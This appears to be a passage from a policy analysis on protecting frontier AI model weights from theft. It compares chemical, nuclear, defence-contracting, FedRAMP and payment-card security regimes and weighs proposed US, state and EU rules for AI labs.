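The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards were meant to stop terrorists from attacking chemical sites or stealing from them. More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of such a site. The rules applied only to sites with certain quantities of dangerous chemicals. The government sorted the sites it judged high-risk into four tiers and expected stricter security from the higher tiers.

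Covered sites had to achieve 18 outcomes, such as deterring theft, controlling access and protecting computer systems, but could choose how. Each site assessed its weaknesses and wrote a security plan, which the government reviewed. For example, a factory might fence its whole site, while a university with dangerous chemicals in one building could control only that building's doors.

This approach would suit AI labs fairly well. A lab with its own data centre and a lab that rents from three cloud providers can't sensibly follow identical instructions, but both could show how they would stop someone from copying the weights. Mitch and colleagues point out that such plans are hard for small companies to write and for regulators to review in large numbers. Neither problem is serious for frontier labs, because there are only a handful of them and most are very rich.

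A bigger problem is that advice on achieving a required outcome can become useless even when the outcome stays the same. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office found that the Department of Homeland Security had not reviewed or updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical sites in more than a decade, and some sites thought the guidance no longer applied to them. Advice on protecting model weights could be out of date within a year, so a regulator would need enough technical staff to keep revising it.

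The legal authority for the chemical security rules expired in July 2023. Mitch and colleagues note that CISA, the agency in charge, could no longer enforce them. Sites could keep their guards and fences, but CISA couldn't make them repair a broken alarm or follow their security plans. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act can lapse in the same way.

The government still held the sites' old security plans and assessments of their weaknesses. In January 2024 an intruder got into the CISA system that stored them, although CISA later said it had found no evidence that the intruder took any data. An AI regulator that collected every lab's security plans would face the same danger, because the plans would help a thief steal weights. The regulator might do better to read the plans at the labs than to keep copies.

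Attacks on chemical sites are rare, so it is very hard to tell whether the rules prevented any. If there would be one attack every 20 years on average without the rules, there would still be about an 86 per cent chance of none in the first three years after the rules lapsed, so a period without attacks is weak evidence either way. The clearest benefit on record is probably the terrorist watchlist screening described earlier, though it doesn't show that anyone it flagged had planned an attack.

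### How far the comparison with weights holds

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can begin with the site because anyone attacking a reactor has to go there. Guards therefore know where the attackers must go and can see when an attack has begun. Someone stealing model weights can work from another continent and needs only one of the many copies that a lab may keep. Inspecting the main data centre would not help if the thief took a forgotten snapshot from a contractor. A regulator would therefore have to begin with the model and ask for a list of every place that holds its weights.

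The nuclear sites most comparable to an AI lab may be two fuel factories, in Virginia and Tennessee, which handle highly enriched uranium or plutonium. They have to defend against theft as well as sabotage. They also have to account for their material, so a sufficiently large theft should eventually show up as a shortage. But copying weights causes no shortage, so a lab has to rely on its records of access and network traffic to detect theft.

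Engineers can restore power after a blackout and fix the cause, but nobody can recall stolen weights. An AI regulator therefore has more reason than NERC to inspect companies before an incident, and less reason to rely on fines afterwards.

Mock attacks would be more valuable for weights than for reactors, because real thefts of weights may go undetected, and defenders can't learn from thefts they don't know about. They would also be harder to run. A mock ground assault on a plant produces a clear result fairly quickly, but a realistic attempt to copy weights might last for months and involve a bribed employee, a cloud provider and a flaw in a chip. Testing every three years would also be too infrequent, since several generations of models could be released and replaced between tests.

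The NRC's 2025 results show how much harder digital security can be than other kinds, even for a regime with decades of practice. At power plants, 26 completed cybersecurity inspections produced 41 of the year's 61 security findings, while 27 inspections of security training produced none. The NRC began routine cybersecurity inspections only in 2022 and expects the number of findings to fall as plants' programmes mature. Most of the year's security findings were also minor. But an AI regulator would start with the kind of security at which nuclear plants currently do worst, and the developers it regulated would face more capable attackers.

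AI's lack of a public disaster may be the hardest political difference to overcome. The electricity industry had voluntary standards for decades before the 2003 blackout led Congress to make them compulsory, and the attacks of 2001 ended an earlier attempt to hand the NRC's mock attacks over to the industry. Mitch and colleagues note that there is little precedent for a security failure at an AI company causing serious harm to society. The chemical rules are a more hopeful example, because the government adopted them to prevent a catastrophe rather than in response to one. If a foreign intelligence service secretly stole a lab's weights, a classified briefing might be the only thing pushing Congress to act.

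## What do defence contracting, government cloud and payment card rules show?

A government can get better security from a company that wants its business by writing the requirements into the contract, without waiting for a disaster or a new law. Card companies do the same with shops. Frontier labs might accept requirements for weight security on similar terms, since most of them want government customers. How well this would work depends on who checks that the companies comply.

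### Companies that hold government secrets

The National Industrial Security Program, which dates from 1993, covers private companies that handle classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees them for the Pentagon and many other agencies. A company can join only when a contract requires access to classified information and a government agency or a company already in the programme sponsors it.

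The company then needs a facility clearance, which despite its name is a judgement about the company and not just its building. Getting one involves several steps:

1. The company shows that it is organised under American law and declares its foreign owners, directors, lenders and customers.
2. Its top manager, board chair, security officer and head of insider-threat work get personal clearances.
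3. It signs an agreement to follow the government's security rules and admit its inspectors.
4. Employees who will see the secrets get clearances of their own.
5. If the company will keep secrets on its premises, DCSA checks the rooms, safes and computers.

DCSA periodically reviews the company and rates it on a five-grade scale from "superior" to "unsatisfactory". A company that does not fix serious faults can lose its clearance and therefore its classified work. For a company that makes only weapons, this is a much stronger threat than the fines in the electricity industry.

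Foreign investors can own part or all of a cleared company if the company keeps them away from classified information. The arrangement depends on how much power the investor has.

| Foreign investor's position | Usual arrangement |
|---|---|
| Owns shares but can't choose a director | The board formally resolves to keep the investor out of classified matters |
| Can choose a director but doesn't control the company | A cleared American with no ties to the investor joins the board to protect the secrets |
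| Controls the company | Several such directors join the board, and the company may lose access to the most sensitive information, or cleared Americans take over the investor's votes |

Many frontier labs would have to make such arrangements. On the government's questionnaire, companies report any foreign holding of 5 per cent or more, and whether foreign customers together supply 30 per cent or more of revenue. SoftBank, a Japanese group, is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, and a lab that sells subscriptions worldwide could easily pass the revenue threshold. Passing it leads to closer scrutiny but not automatic refusal. The lab would also need executives who can get clearances and American staff for the classified projects.

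Large companies often put their classified work in a separate subsidiary. A lab could do the same and meet every requirement without making its main weights any safer, because the programme protects classified information and a commercial model's weights are normally unclassified. Officials can't easily classify those weights, because the executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls, which excludes a model that a lab trained with its own money. Nuclear weapons design is an exception, since a 1946 law made it secret no matter who worked it out.

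### Taking suppliers at their word

Many defence suppliers never see classified documents but hold sensitive ones, such as drawings of aircraft parts. The government calls this controlled unclassified information. Contract clause 252.204-7012 requires suppliers to protect it, and since 2017 they have had to follow NIST's SP 800-171, a list of 110 security controls. For eight years the government mostly relied on contractors to report their own compliance, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*.

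Auditors who inspected contractors directly found poor security. The DoD Inspector General (2019), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found faults at nine contractors, including weak passwords and unpatched software. Some contractors also failed to oversee the outside companies that protected their networks, much as a lab might fail to check on its cloud provider. A 2022 review of ten research contractors found all of them in breach of security rules. Five didn't control the use of removable drives, and one had no plan for responding to an attack. The DoD Inspector General blamed the Pentagon's contracting officers, who had not checked whether contractors complied.

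These audits covered very few companies, and auditors may have picked ones that looked risky, but contractors' own scores suggest that the problem is widespread. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each missing control, so a score can fall well below zero. Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reports a survey of 302 contractors whose average score was 51. This was the highest average in five years, and it had first risen above zero only the year before, eight years after the controls became compulsory.

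As scores rose, contractors trusted them less. Only 65 per cent were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate, down from 89 per cent in 2025 and 94 per cent in 2024. CyberSheath, which commissioned the survey, sells compliance services and benefits from such doubts. The researchers did the survey in May 2026, when contractors still expected outside assessments to begin that November. Confidence may therefore have fallen because many contractors were examining their networks properly for the first time, a more hopeful explanation than dishonesty.

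Self-assessment has more force when lying is expensive. A contractor that bills the government while misstating its security may be committing fraud, even if nobody breaks in. Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* cites settlements of $4.6 million by MORSE Corp and $875,000 by Georgia Tech's research arm. MORSE reported a security score of 104, but a consultant later put the true figure at minus 142, and MORSE took almost a year to correct the record. The gap shows how wrong a self-assessment can be. However, the government can pursue only a few such cases. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, the inspector general supported five fraud investigations of this kind between 2022 and late 2023.

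### CMMC: checks, then a pause

The Pentagon designed the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check contractors' security instead of relying on trust. It announced the scheme in 2019, simplified it after complaints about cost, and finished the current version in 2024. Level 1 covers basic precautions for ordinary contract information, and Level 2 covers the 110 controls. Level 3 adds stronger controls and a government assessment for important programmes that face the most sophisticated attackers. The Pentagon planned to introduce the scheme over three years.

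| Phase | Planned start | What it would add | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 10 November 2025 | Contractors assess themselves | In force |
| II | 10 November 2026 | Outside firms assess many Level 2 contractors | Suspended |
| III | November 2027 | Government teams assess Level 3 contractors | Suspended |
| IV | November 2028 | The scheme applies to all covered contracts | Suspended |

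On 13 July 2026, the Pentagon suspended outside assessments four months before they were due to start. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) attributes the suspension to "prohibitive compliance costs" that were driving innovative companies away. Contractors still have to meet the 110 controls and assess themselves, and the government still checks a few contractors directly.

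Most of that cost is for the security itself rather than the assessment. The Pentagon estimates, according to CSIS, that a small company would spend about $102,000 on its first outside assessment, including preparation and roughly $31,000 for the assessor. The Small Business Administration puts the total, with new equipment and staff, at up to $594,000. At that upper figure, the assessor's fee is about 5 per cent of the total and the whole assessment about 17 per cent. A contractor that had actually followed the controls since 2017 would already have paid for most of the rest.

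A shortage of assessors is a better argument for delay. By late 2025 there were 92 approved assessment firms with 633 certified assessors, while ExecutiveGov's *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* puts the number of contractors needing Level 2 certification at about 80,000. Certificates last three years, so assessors would have to assess nearly 27,000 companies a year. If they worked in teams of three, each team would have to finish an assessment every two working days. GAO, Congress's auditor, criticised the Pentagon in *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) for having no plan for such a shortage.

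The Pentagon received more than 1,100 industry comments, over half of which supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). That is weak evidence that the checks were a bad idea, since the companies that would have to pay for them had the most reason to comment. In CyberSheath's survey, 90 per cent of contractors favoured a legal minimum standard. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* describes the options before the Pentagon's task force, including clearer guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security schemes, and a narrower restart of Phase II. By 30 October the Pentagon had approved none of them.

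The pause was hardest on contractors that had prepared early. The law firm Pillsbury notes that officials had to remove outside assessments from existing contracts as well as new ones, so a company that had already paid for its certificate lost part of its advantage over rivals that had waited. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most respondents to another industry survey already had Level 2 or were still working towards it, so many evidently expect the checks to return. But labs deciding whether to spend billions of dollars on a future security standard would have good reason to consider how the pause affected contractors that prepared early.

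A scheme for frontier labs would avoid CMMC's worst practical problems because the labs are few and rich, but it would lack assessors who understand the subject. An assessor who can check whether a machine-parts maker encrypts its laptops may not know how to test an egress limit or an accelerator's firmware. CMMC Level 3, which uses government assessors, is the closest match to what a lab needs, but the Pentagon suspended it before it began.

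### FedRAMP: one approval for many agencies

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, approves cloud services for US government use. Before it started in 2011, each agency had to examine a provider's security for itself. Under FedRAMP, one agency's approval gives the others a file of evidence that they can reuse. The traditional process works like this:

1. The provider finds an agency that wants its service and will sponsor it.
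2. They decide how much harm a breach would do: low, moderate or high.
3. The provider puts the matching controls from SP 800-53 in place (323 for moderate and 410 for high) and documents each of them.
4. An accredited outside firm, which the provider usually hires and pays, tests the controls.
5. The agency decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and FedRAMP reviews the file.
6. The provider scans for weaknesses every month and has a new outside assessment every year.

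FedRAMP approval through a sponsoring agency has typically taken a year or more and cost from a few hundred thousand dollars to several million. A small provider may never find a sponsor, because the sponsoring agency does most of the work and other agencies benefit. In March 2025 FedRAMP began a redesign called 20x, which removes the need for a sponsor and replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks. It started with low-risk services and approved the first of them within months. That August, FedRAMP gave priority to AI chat services.

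Automated checks improve on documents that are out of date by the time anyone reads them. A program can test every hour whether a storage area is open to the public, while an assessor might look once a year. But a program can only test what someone has turned into a measurable setting. It can't easily detect whether a technician has taken a bribe, or whether a lab gives too many researchers access for good but insufficient reasons.

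FedRAMP would also protect the wrong thing for a lab. It protects government data inside a service, and the provider draws a boundary around the systems that handle that data. A lab's training cluster, which holds the newest weights, can be outside that boundary. Mitch and colleagues propose extending FedRAMP to AI developers, but this would not help much against weight theft unless the boundary moved to include the training cluster.

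Approval does not guarantee security, even for systems inside the boundary. Microsoft's email service had FedRAMP approval when Storm-0558 used an old signing key to read the State Department's messages. An assessor working through several hundred controls could easily have noted that Microsoft had a process for managing keys without examining it further.

### Payment cards: a private standard

Shops that accept payment cards follow security rules written by the card industry rather than by a legislature. Five card companies, including Visa and Mastercard, set up a council in 2006 to maintain these rules, called the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. Visa has contracts that bind the banks that process payments, and those banks bind the shops through contracts of their own. If a shop breaks the rules, the card company can charge the bank, which passes the cost on to the shop. In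 the worst case the shop can no longer take cards, and few shops could stay in business without them.

The checks depend on a merchant's size. A merchant with more than six million transactions a year on one card network generally needs a full annual assessment by a qualified assessor, who may be an outsider or a trained employee. Most smaller merchants assess themselves with a questionnaire. This makes sensible use of scarce assessors, but attackers can target smaller merchants too.

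Many companies pass the assessment and later fall out of compliance. Verizon, which sells these assessments, found that only about 28 per cent of the organisations it examined in 2019 were fully compliant at an interim check, down from 55 per cent in 2016. The figure rose to 43 per cent in 2020. Most of these organisations had hired an assessor, so they may well have done better than companies that only filled in the questionnaire.

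The figures look worse than they are, because a company fails if it is missing a single control. If a standard had 250 controls and a company kept each one working 99.5 per cent of the time, and failures were independent, all 250 would be working at once only about 29 per cent of the time. The danger depends on which control has failed, since an out-of-date training record would hardly help a thief but a forgotten administrator account might be enough.

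Target, the American retailer, passed its payment card security assessment in September 2013. Within about three months, thieves had stolen some 40 million card numbers from it. Visa has argued that breached companies turn out not to have been fully compliant at the time. This may well be true, but it is very hard to disprove, because an investigator who checks hundreds of controls after a breach will nearly always find one that wasn't working.

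The standard's most useful rule for a lab is probably its ban on keeping some data after use. Shops must not store a card's three-digit security code after the payment goes through, however well they could protect it. Many shops go further and never hold card numbers, leaving them to a payment company. This makes compliance cheaper and leaves less to steal. A lab could similarly delete old training snapshots and let contractors use a model without giving them its weights.

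### Suppliers and assessors

Thieves got into Target's network with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor that had no reason to handle card numbers. Large defence contractors try to prevent such breaches by imposing strict rules on all their suppliers. CSIS reports that they increasingly demand Level 2 from small suppliers that hold no sensitive information, in case they need to share some with them later. This protects the large contractors from blame, but small suppliers such as machine shops have to spend heavily to protect information they don't have.

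Confusion about what needs protection makes this worse. According to SC Media, contractors told the Pentagon that officials mark controlled information inconsistently, so a cautious company treats everything as sensitive. Model weights are easier to define than a category of documents, though a rule would still have to cover training snapshots, compressed copies and versions that customers have adapted. With a clear definition, a lab could apply its strictest terms only to the few suppliers that can access those files and make sure that other suppliers have no access.

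Outside assessors help, but they need to be checked too. The Pentagon created the CMMC programme because it had trusted contractors without checking them, and the programme then made the same mistake with its assessors. The DoD Inspector General (2025) examined 11 firms approved to carry out CMMC assessments and found that the scheme's accreditation body had skipped steps in approving all of them. In four cases it had not verified that the person in charge of quality control held the right certificate. These were faults in the paperwork, so the firms may still have been competent.

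The way assessors get paid is a more serious weakness. CMMC contractors, cloud providers and merchants usually choose and pay the firm that assesses them, so a firm known for failing its clients will attract few new ones. Because there are only a few AI labs, losing one as a client could cost an assessor a large share of its income. DCSA's inspectors don't have this problem because the government pays them. A lab scheme could gain some of the same independence if all the labs paid into one fund and someone other than the labs assigned the assessors.

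SimIS's *Pentagon CIO on CMMC Reform* reports that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said "Compliance doesn't equal security". Davies wants continuous checks that keep up with the threat, instead of a certificate that describes one moment. That criticism is fair for a three-year certificate, but it is a weak reason to return to self-assessment, which also describes one moment and which nobody else has verified. Several contractors in the 2022 audit had left hard drives unencrypted and old accounts open, and an outside assessor with a simple checklist would have caught both.

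### Guarding someone else's secret

A cleared contractor guards something that belongs to its customer, the government. The government decides what is secret and how carefully to protect it, and it bears much of the loss if the secret gets out. It also pays for much of the protection, as part of what it buys from the contractor. CSIS explains that some contractors can bill allowable security costs to the government directly, while those on fixed-price contracts must include them in their bids.

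A lab guards its own product, so it decides which threats are worth protecting against and pays for the protection itself. Its ordinary customers want a fast, cheap and capable model, and few would pay extra to keep the weights from a foreign intelligence service. A contractor can also lock a missile design in a safe until an engineer needs it, whereas a lab has to keep copies of its weights running on thousands of chips to earn money.

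The threat of losing government work is also weaker for a lab than for a weapons maker. In the earlier example, buying the expensive security programme left the lab $1.2 billion worse off. The threat of losing government contracts would change the lab's decision only if they brought in more than that in profit. A lab with hundreds of millions of ordinary users might prefer to give up the contracts.

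The two roles meet when a lab installs its model on a classified network. The government's rules then apply to the people, rooms and machines around that copy. But the lab may also keep the same weights in several commercial data centres, under whatever security it has chosen. A thief who can't steal the classified copy can try to steal one of those.

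## Should weight security be required by law, made a condition of contracts, or left voluntary?

Congress would probably have to pass a law to protect the weights in a lab's commercial data centres whether or not the lab wants government work. Mitch and colleagues set out four options, ranging from a compulsory regime to leaving labs mostly alone.

| Option | Who runs it | Whom it covers | How anyone checks | Penalties |
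|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-AI, a law | A new AI Safety and Security Institute, built from CAISI | All developers of general-purpose models, in tiers | Inspections, audits, government test attacks and incident reports | Fines, a halt to training or release, public naming |
| SecureAI, a condition of federal use | The FedRAMP office | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Outside assessors and regular scans | Suspension or loss of approval |
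| FASSO, industry certification | A consortium of developers | Developers that choose to join | Self-assessment and outside audits | Loss of the certificate, public naming |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each lab | Nobody has to take part | No common checks | None |

### SAFE-AI: a law with inspectors

Under SAFE-AI, a five-member board appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate would sort developers by how much computing they used to train their models, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). A FLOP is a single arithmetic calculation.

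| Tier | Training computing | Security | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Baseline controls, plus a plan to stop state attackers | Regular audits, government test attacks, continuous reporting |
| 2 | 10²³ to 10²⁶ FLOP | Baseline controls and a security plan | Yearly audits |
| 3 | Less than 10²³ FLOP | Baseline controls | The developer registers its models and certifies itself |

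The baseline would be roughly SL3, and the extra requirements for Tier 1 would be meant to achieve SL3 to SL4. Even the strictest of the four options therefore would not require SL5 for commercial models. Labs would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours of discovering them and send the institute a quarterly summary of lesser ones. Employees could report violations confidentially.

A lab that failed an audit would first get time to correct the faults, perhaps 90 days for moderate ones and 30 for critical ones. If it missed the deadline, fines would start at $100,000 for problems such as missing documents. For a systemic failure, they would start at $10 million, possibly with another $5 million a day until the lab fixed it. Mitch and colleagues suggest capping the total at a share of annual revenue, such as 2 per cent.

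These fines look small compared with the cost of stopping a state. The daily fines would take about eight months to reach the $1.2 billion needed to change the lab's decision in the earlier example, and the cap would keep them below that amount at any lab with less than $60 billion in revenue. The institute's power to halt training would probably worry executives more, since a lab could lose its place among the leaders after a few idle months.

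The amount of computing used in training is easy to measure but is only a rough guide to which weights are worth stealing. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which would have put the best model of its day in Tier 2. Better methods also reduce the computing a model needs. If they keep halving it every eight months, matching a model that just reaches Tier 1 today would take only an eighth as much computing in two years, and the new model would fall into Tier 2. The board would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover the same abilities.

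### SecureAI: a condition of federal use

SecureAI could take effect without an act of Congress. The White House budget office would issue a policy, and a new clause in federal contracts would make it binding. An extension of FedRAMP, the approval scheme for cloud services, would then set each model's security level according to the government data it handles.

| Level | Example of use | Matching RAND level |
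|---|---|---|
| Low | Personnel or financial records | SL1 to SL3 |
| Moderate | Law enforcement or critical infrastructure data | SL4 |
| High | Secret and Top Secret data | SL5 |

The developer would hire an accredited assessor and submit a security plan. Approval might last two years, during which the developer would have to report incidents, scan for weaknesses and have major model updates reassessed. If the developer didn't fix its faults, the FedRAMP office could suspend or withdraw the approval and alert other agencies that use the model.

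SecureAI's levels depend on the damage that could follow if someone compromised the model "during development", so its requirements should extend to the training cluster. This is an important improvement on ordinary FedRAMP approval, whose boundary can leave the cluster out.

But the sensitivity of the government's data is a poor guide to the value of the weights. A lab's newest model might need only SL1 to SL3 if an agency used it to sort job applications, though a foreign intelligence service would want it just as much. At the top level, the requirement would be too strict. RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024, and agencies already use commercial models on classified networks. The FedRAMP office would have to withdraw those models or waive its own rule, and it would almost certainly choose the waiver because the White House is pressing agencies to adopt AI quickly.

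### FASSO: certification by the industry

Under the third option, labs would set up a consortium whose committees would write standards, accredit auditors, award certificates and settle disputes. Government officials could attend but not vote. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept the consortium's decisions. A public register would show which models it had certified.

The main advantage is that people who run frontier labs would write the rules. They know which controls would stop a thief and which would only slow research, and they could update the rules faster than a government agency. But they would also have an interest in setting a standard their own companies already meet.

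It is less clear what would make a lab join, or stay after a bad audit. Shops follow the payment card standard because they need to accept cards. Labs similarly need chips and data centres. Belfield suggests that governments could let only companies that follow the rules accumulate enough advanced chips for a frontier training run. Cloud providers could also use their contracts to refuse to host an uncertified lab's newest weights. That would give the consortium real power, but the largest providers compete with the labs they host. A lab that lost its hosting could argue that its rivals had used security as an excuse to shut it out, and competition authorities might agree.

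### Self-regulation with help

In the fourth option, agencies offer warnings, test attacks, help with vetting, and common standards, and each lab decides what to accept. The US government now does something close to this under NSPM-11 and Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service warns that the order's voluntary review of new models could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part. Voluntary security help could leave similar gaps, and a lab with something embarrassing to hide has the most reason to decline it.

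### How much RAND's ratings are worth

Mitch and colleagues rate the four options as follows. The last column shows the burden on companies, reversing the original rating of how well each option spares them.

| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-AI | High | High | High |
| SecureAI | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| FASSO | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
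| Self-regulation with help | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are expert judgement rather than measurement. The study's 17 interviews mainly covered which controls labs found difficult and how the government could help, not which option would work best. The burden ratings are also slightly inconsistent, since the study lists the burden of industry certification as moderate in another table.

The order of the ratings is still plausible, because a compulsory scheme covers labs that would not volunteer. But SAFE-AI's "high" security rating assumes that Congress would pass a strict law and give the regulator enough staff to enforce it. A vague law could easily achieve less than a strict contract, and the laws passed so far have been vague about weights.

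### What the law already requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. SB 53 does not set a security level or name a class of attacker, so a lab could comply with a framework that does not cover attacks by foreign intelligence services.

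Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares California's SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, which was then awaiting the governor's signature. All three require similar frameworks that include weight security. They differ more in their reporting deadlines and fines. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeated violations in the other two states.

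The state laws have a serious gap in their coverage of secret theft. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that their definitions of a critical safety incident require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and quietly used it for research, there might be no harm that anyone could identify. The lab could then have no duty under these laws to report even a major theft that it had discovered.

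The European Union goes further in specifying which attackers developers should plan for. Its AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and for the physical infrastructure that holds them. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a developer must state which attackers its defences are meant to stop, including outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers it expects. A lab would struggle to argue that it doesn't expect foreign spies now that the NSA has said they are targeting AI companies. The code also treats the theft of weights as a serious incident in its own right, which a developer should report within five days.

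The code's wording could be awkward for Anthropic, which has signed the code but excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers it promises to stop. Anthropic could reply that it defends against ordinary insiders, an argument the wording allows. Fines under the AI Act can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or $1.2 billion for a lab with revenue of $40 billion. At that level, the security programme would start to be worth buying for the lab in the earlier example.

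These laws are too new to show whether enforcement works. SB 53 has applied for less than a year, the European Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models was due to begin only in August 2026, and the RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most important federal proposal for weight security is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It grew out of a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and divide developers into three groups.

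| Developer | Threshold | Main duties that affect weights |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report stolen weights |
| Large | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a framework that covers weight security, and have an outside audit every year |
| Very large | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years | Hire a licensed organisation to assess its management of catastrophic risk continuously |

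The bill would close the gap in the state laws by treating any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking the reporting and audit rules. The fine for breaking an emergency order to suspend a dangerous model would be up to $10 million a day.

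How well the bill would protect weights depends on rules not yet written. The text calls for large developers to have "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights" but, like SB 53, does not specify an attacker or a security level. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for the frameworks. If those included something like SL4 for the most dangerous models, the law would be close to SAFE-AI. Otherwise, an auditor might only check that a lab had met weak commitments.

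Three details of the bill would weaken it:

- The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, though better methods will let companies train equally dangerous models with less computing.
- A framework has to cover only the developer's own models. Microsoft would have duties for the models it trains but not, as a host, for OpenAI's weights.
- The licensed assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very profitable model could pass that test with poor locks.

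The second of these is probably the worst, because so much of a lab's security depends on its cloud provider. The lab could pass its duties on to the provider by contract, but the Under Secretary would have no direct power over the provider if something went wrong.

The bill would also bar states from imposing their own duties on frontier safety reports, audits and incident reporting. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock called the earlier discussion draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful overall because it would override so many state laws. Bullock was considering AI safety as a whole; for weight security alone, replacing the state laws with the federal bill looks favourable, because the state laws require so little and miss thefts that cause no visible harm.

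Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September, with additions prompted by the Hugging Face attack. LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee that month. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

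### An NSA playbook and the annual defence acts

A more modest bill concentrates on theft by states. The *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced in the House in June 2025, would direct NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook" on protecting advanced AI from states and other attackers with large resources. NSA would have to identify:

- weaknesses in AI data centres and developers that ordinary computer systems don't share
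- the parts of a model, and the ideas behind it, that would help a thief most
- ways to detect, prevent and respond to attacks
- any level of security that labs could not reach without substantial government involvement

NSA would also describe how the government might build advanced AI in its own highly secure facility. The agency would publish general guidance for companies, put sensitive details in a classified annex, and send Congress a final report within 270 days.

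The playbook would not bind anyone, and the bill says that identifying those levels of security doesn't authorise regulation. It would be useful because labs could learn from it what NSA thinks the best attackers can do, which the SL5 Task Force and other outside groups have to guess. Commerce Department officials could later use it to write the minimum requirements under a law such as the FRONTIER Act.

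Two members of the Senate Intelligence Committee introduced a similar bill in November 2025, according to *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*, from Sen. Mark Kelly's office. Congress had not passed it as of February 2026, the date of the copy summarised in AGORA's *S3202 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025).

Section 1513 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 already requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys, and to weigh costs against benefits when setting requirements (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). *CMMC for AI* (Ferraro, Growley and colleagues, 2026) adds that the Pentagon must put the framework into its contract rules and the CMMC certification scheme. The framework will cover contractors that store or host AI for the Pentagon as well as those that develop it, so it includes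 the cloud providers that the FRONTIER Act does not cover.

But section 1513 applies only to AI that the Pentagon acquires. And while CMMC's outside assessments are paused, contractors might largely be assessing their own compliance with the new framework.

The defence and intelligence acts for fiscal year 2027 give Congress another opportunity to legislate on weight security. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept up with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). The same week, the committee approved its annual intelligence bill, which would increase investment in AI and make changes to counterintelligence (Vance, 2026, *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*). By 8 December, the text of the *Michael D. Rogers National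 Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) included the intelligence act. One section sets up a trial of automated tools for protecting the data in AI systems. An earlier House subcommittee text, the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*, proposed a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and weaknesses. Judging by their titles, both measures are meant for the Pentagon's own AI rather than for the weights in a lab's commercial data centres.

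### Who pays

Whether a law or a contract required security, the developer would pay first. That seems fair, since it profits from the model and can pass the cost on to its users. If a lab with $40 billion in revenue spent $2 billion on security and recovered all of it from customers, its prices would rise by 5 per cent. If it were the only lab to do so, some customers would leave for a cheaper rival. A law that made every lab buy similar protection would remove most of that disadvantage, which is the best economic argument for a law over a voluntary promise.

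Cloud providers would have to pay for stronger buildings and networks, then decide which customers to charge. Labs should pay for the shielded rooms that protect their models, rather than sharing the cost with customers such as a hospital that rents storage for its records. In a voluntary system, a lab could avoid the charge by renting an ordinary room, but a law or a contract could require it to use the secure one.

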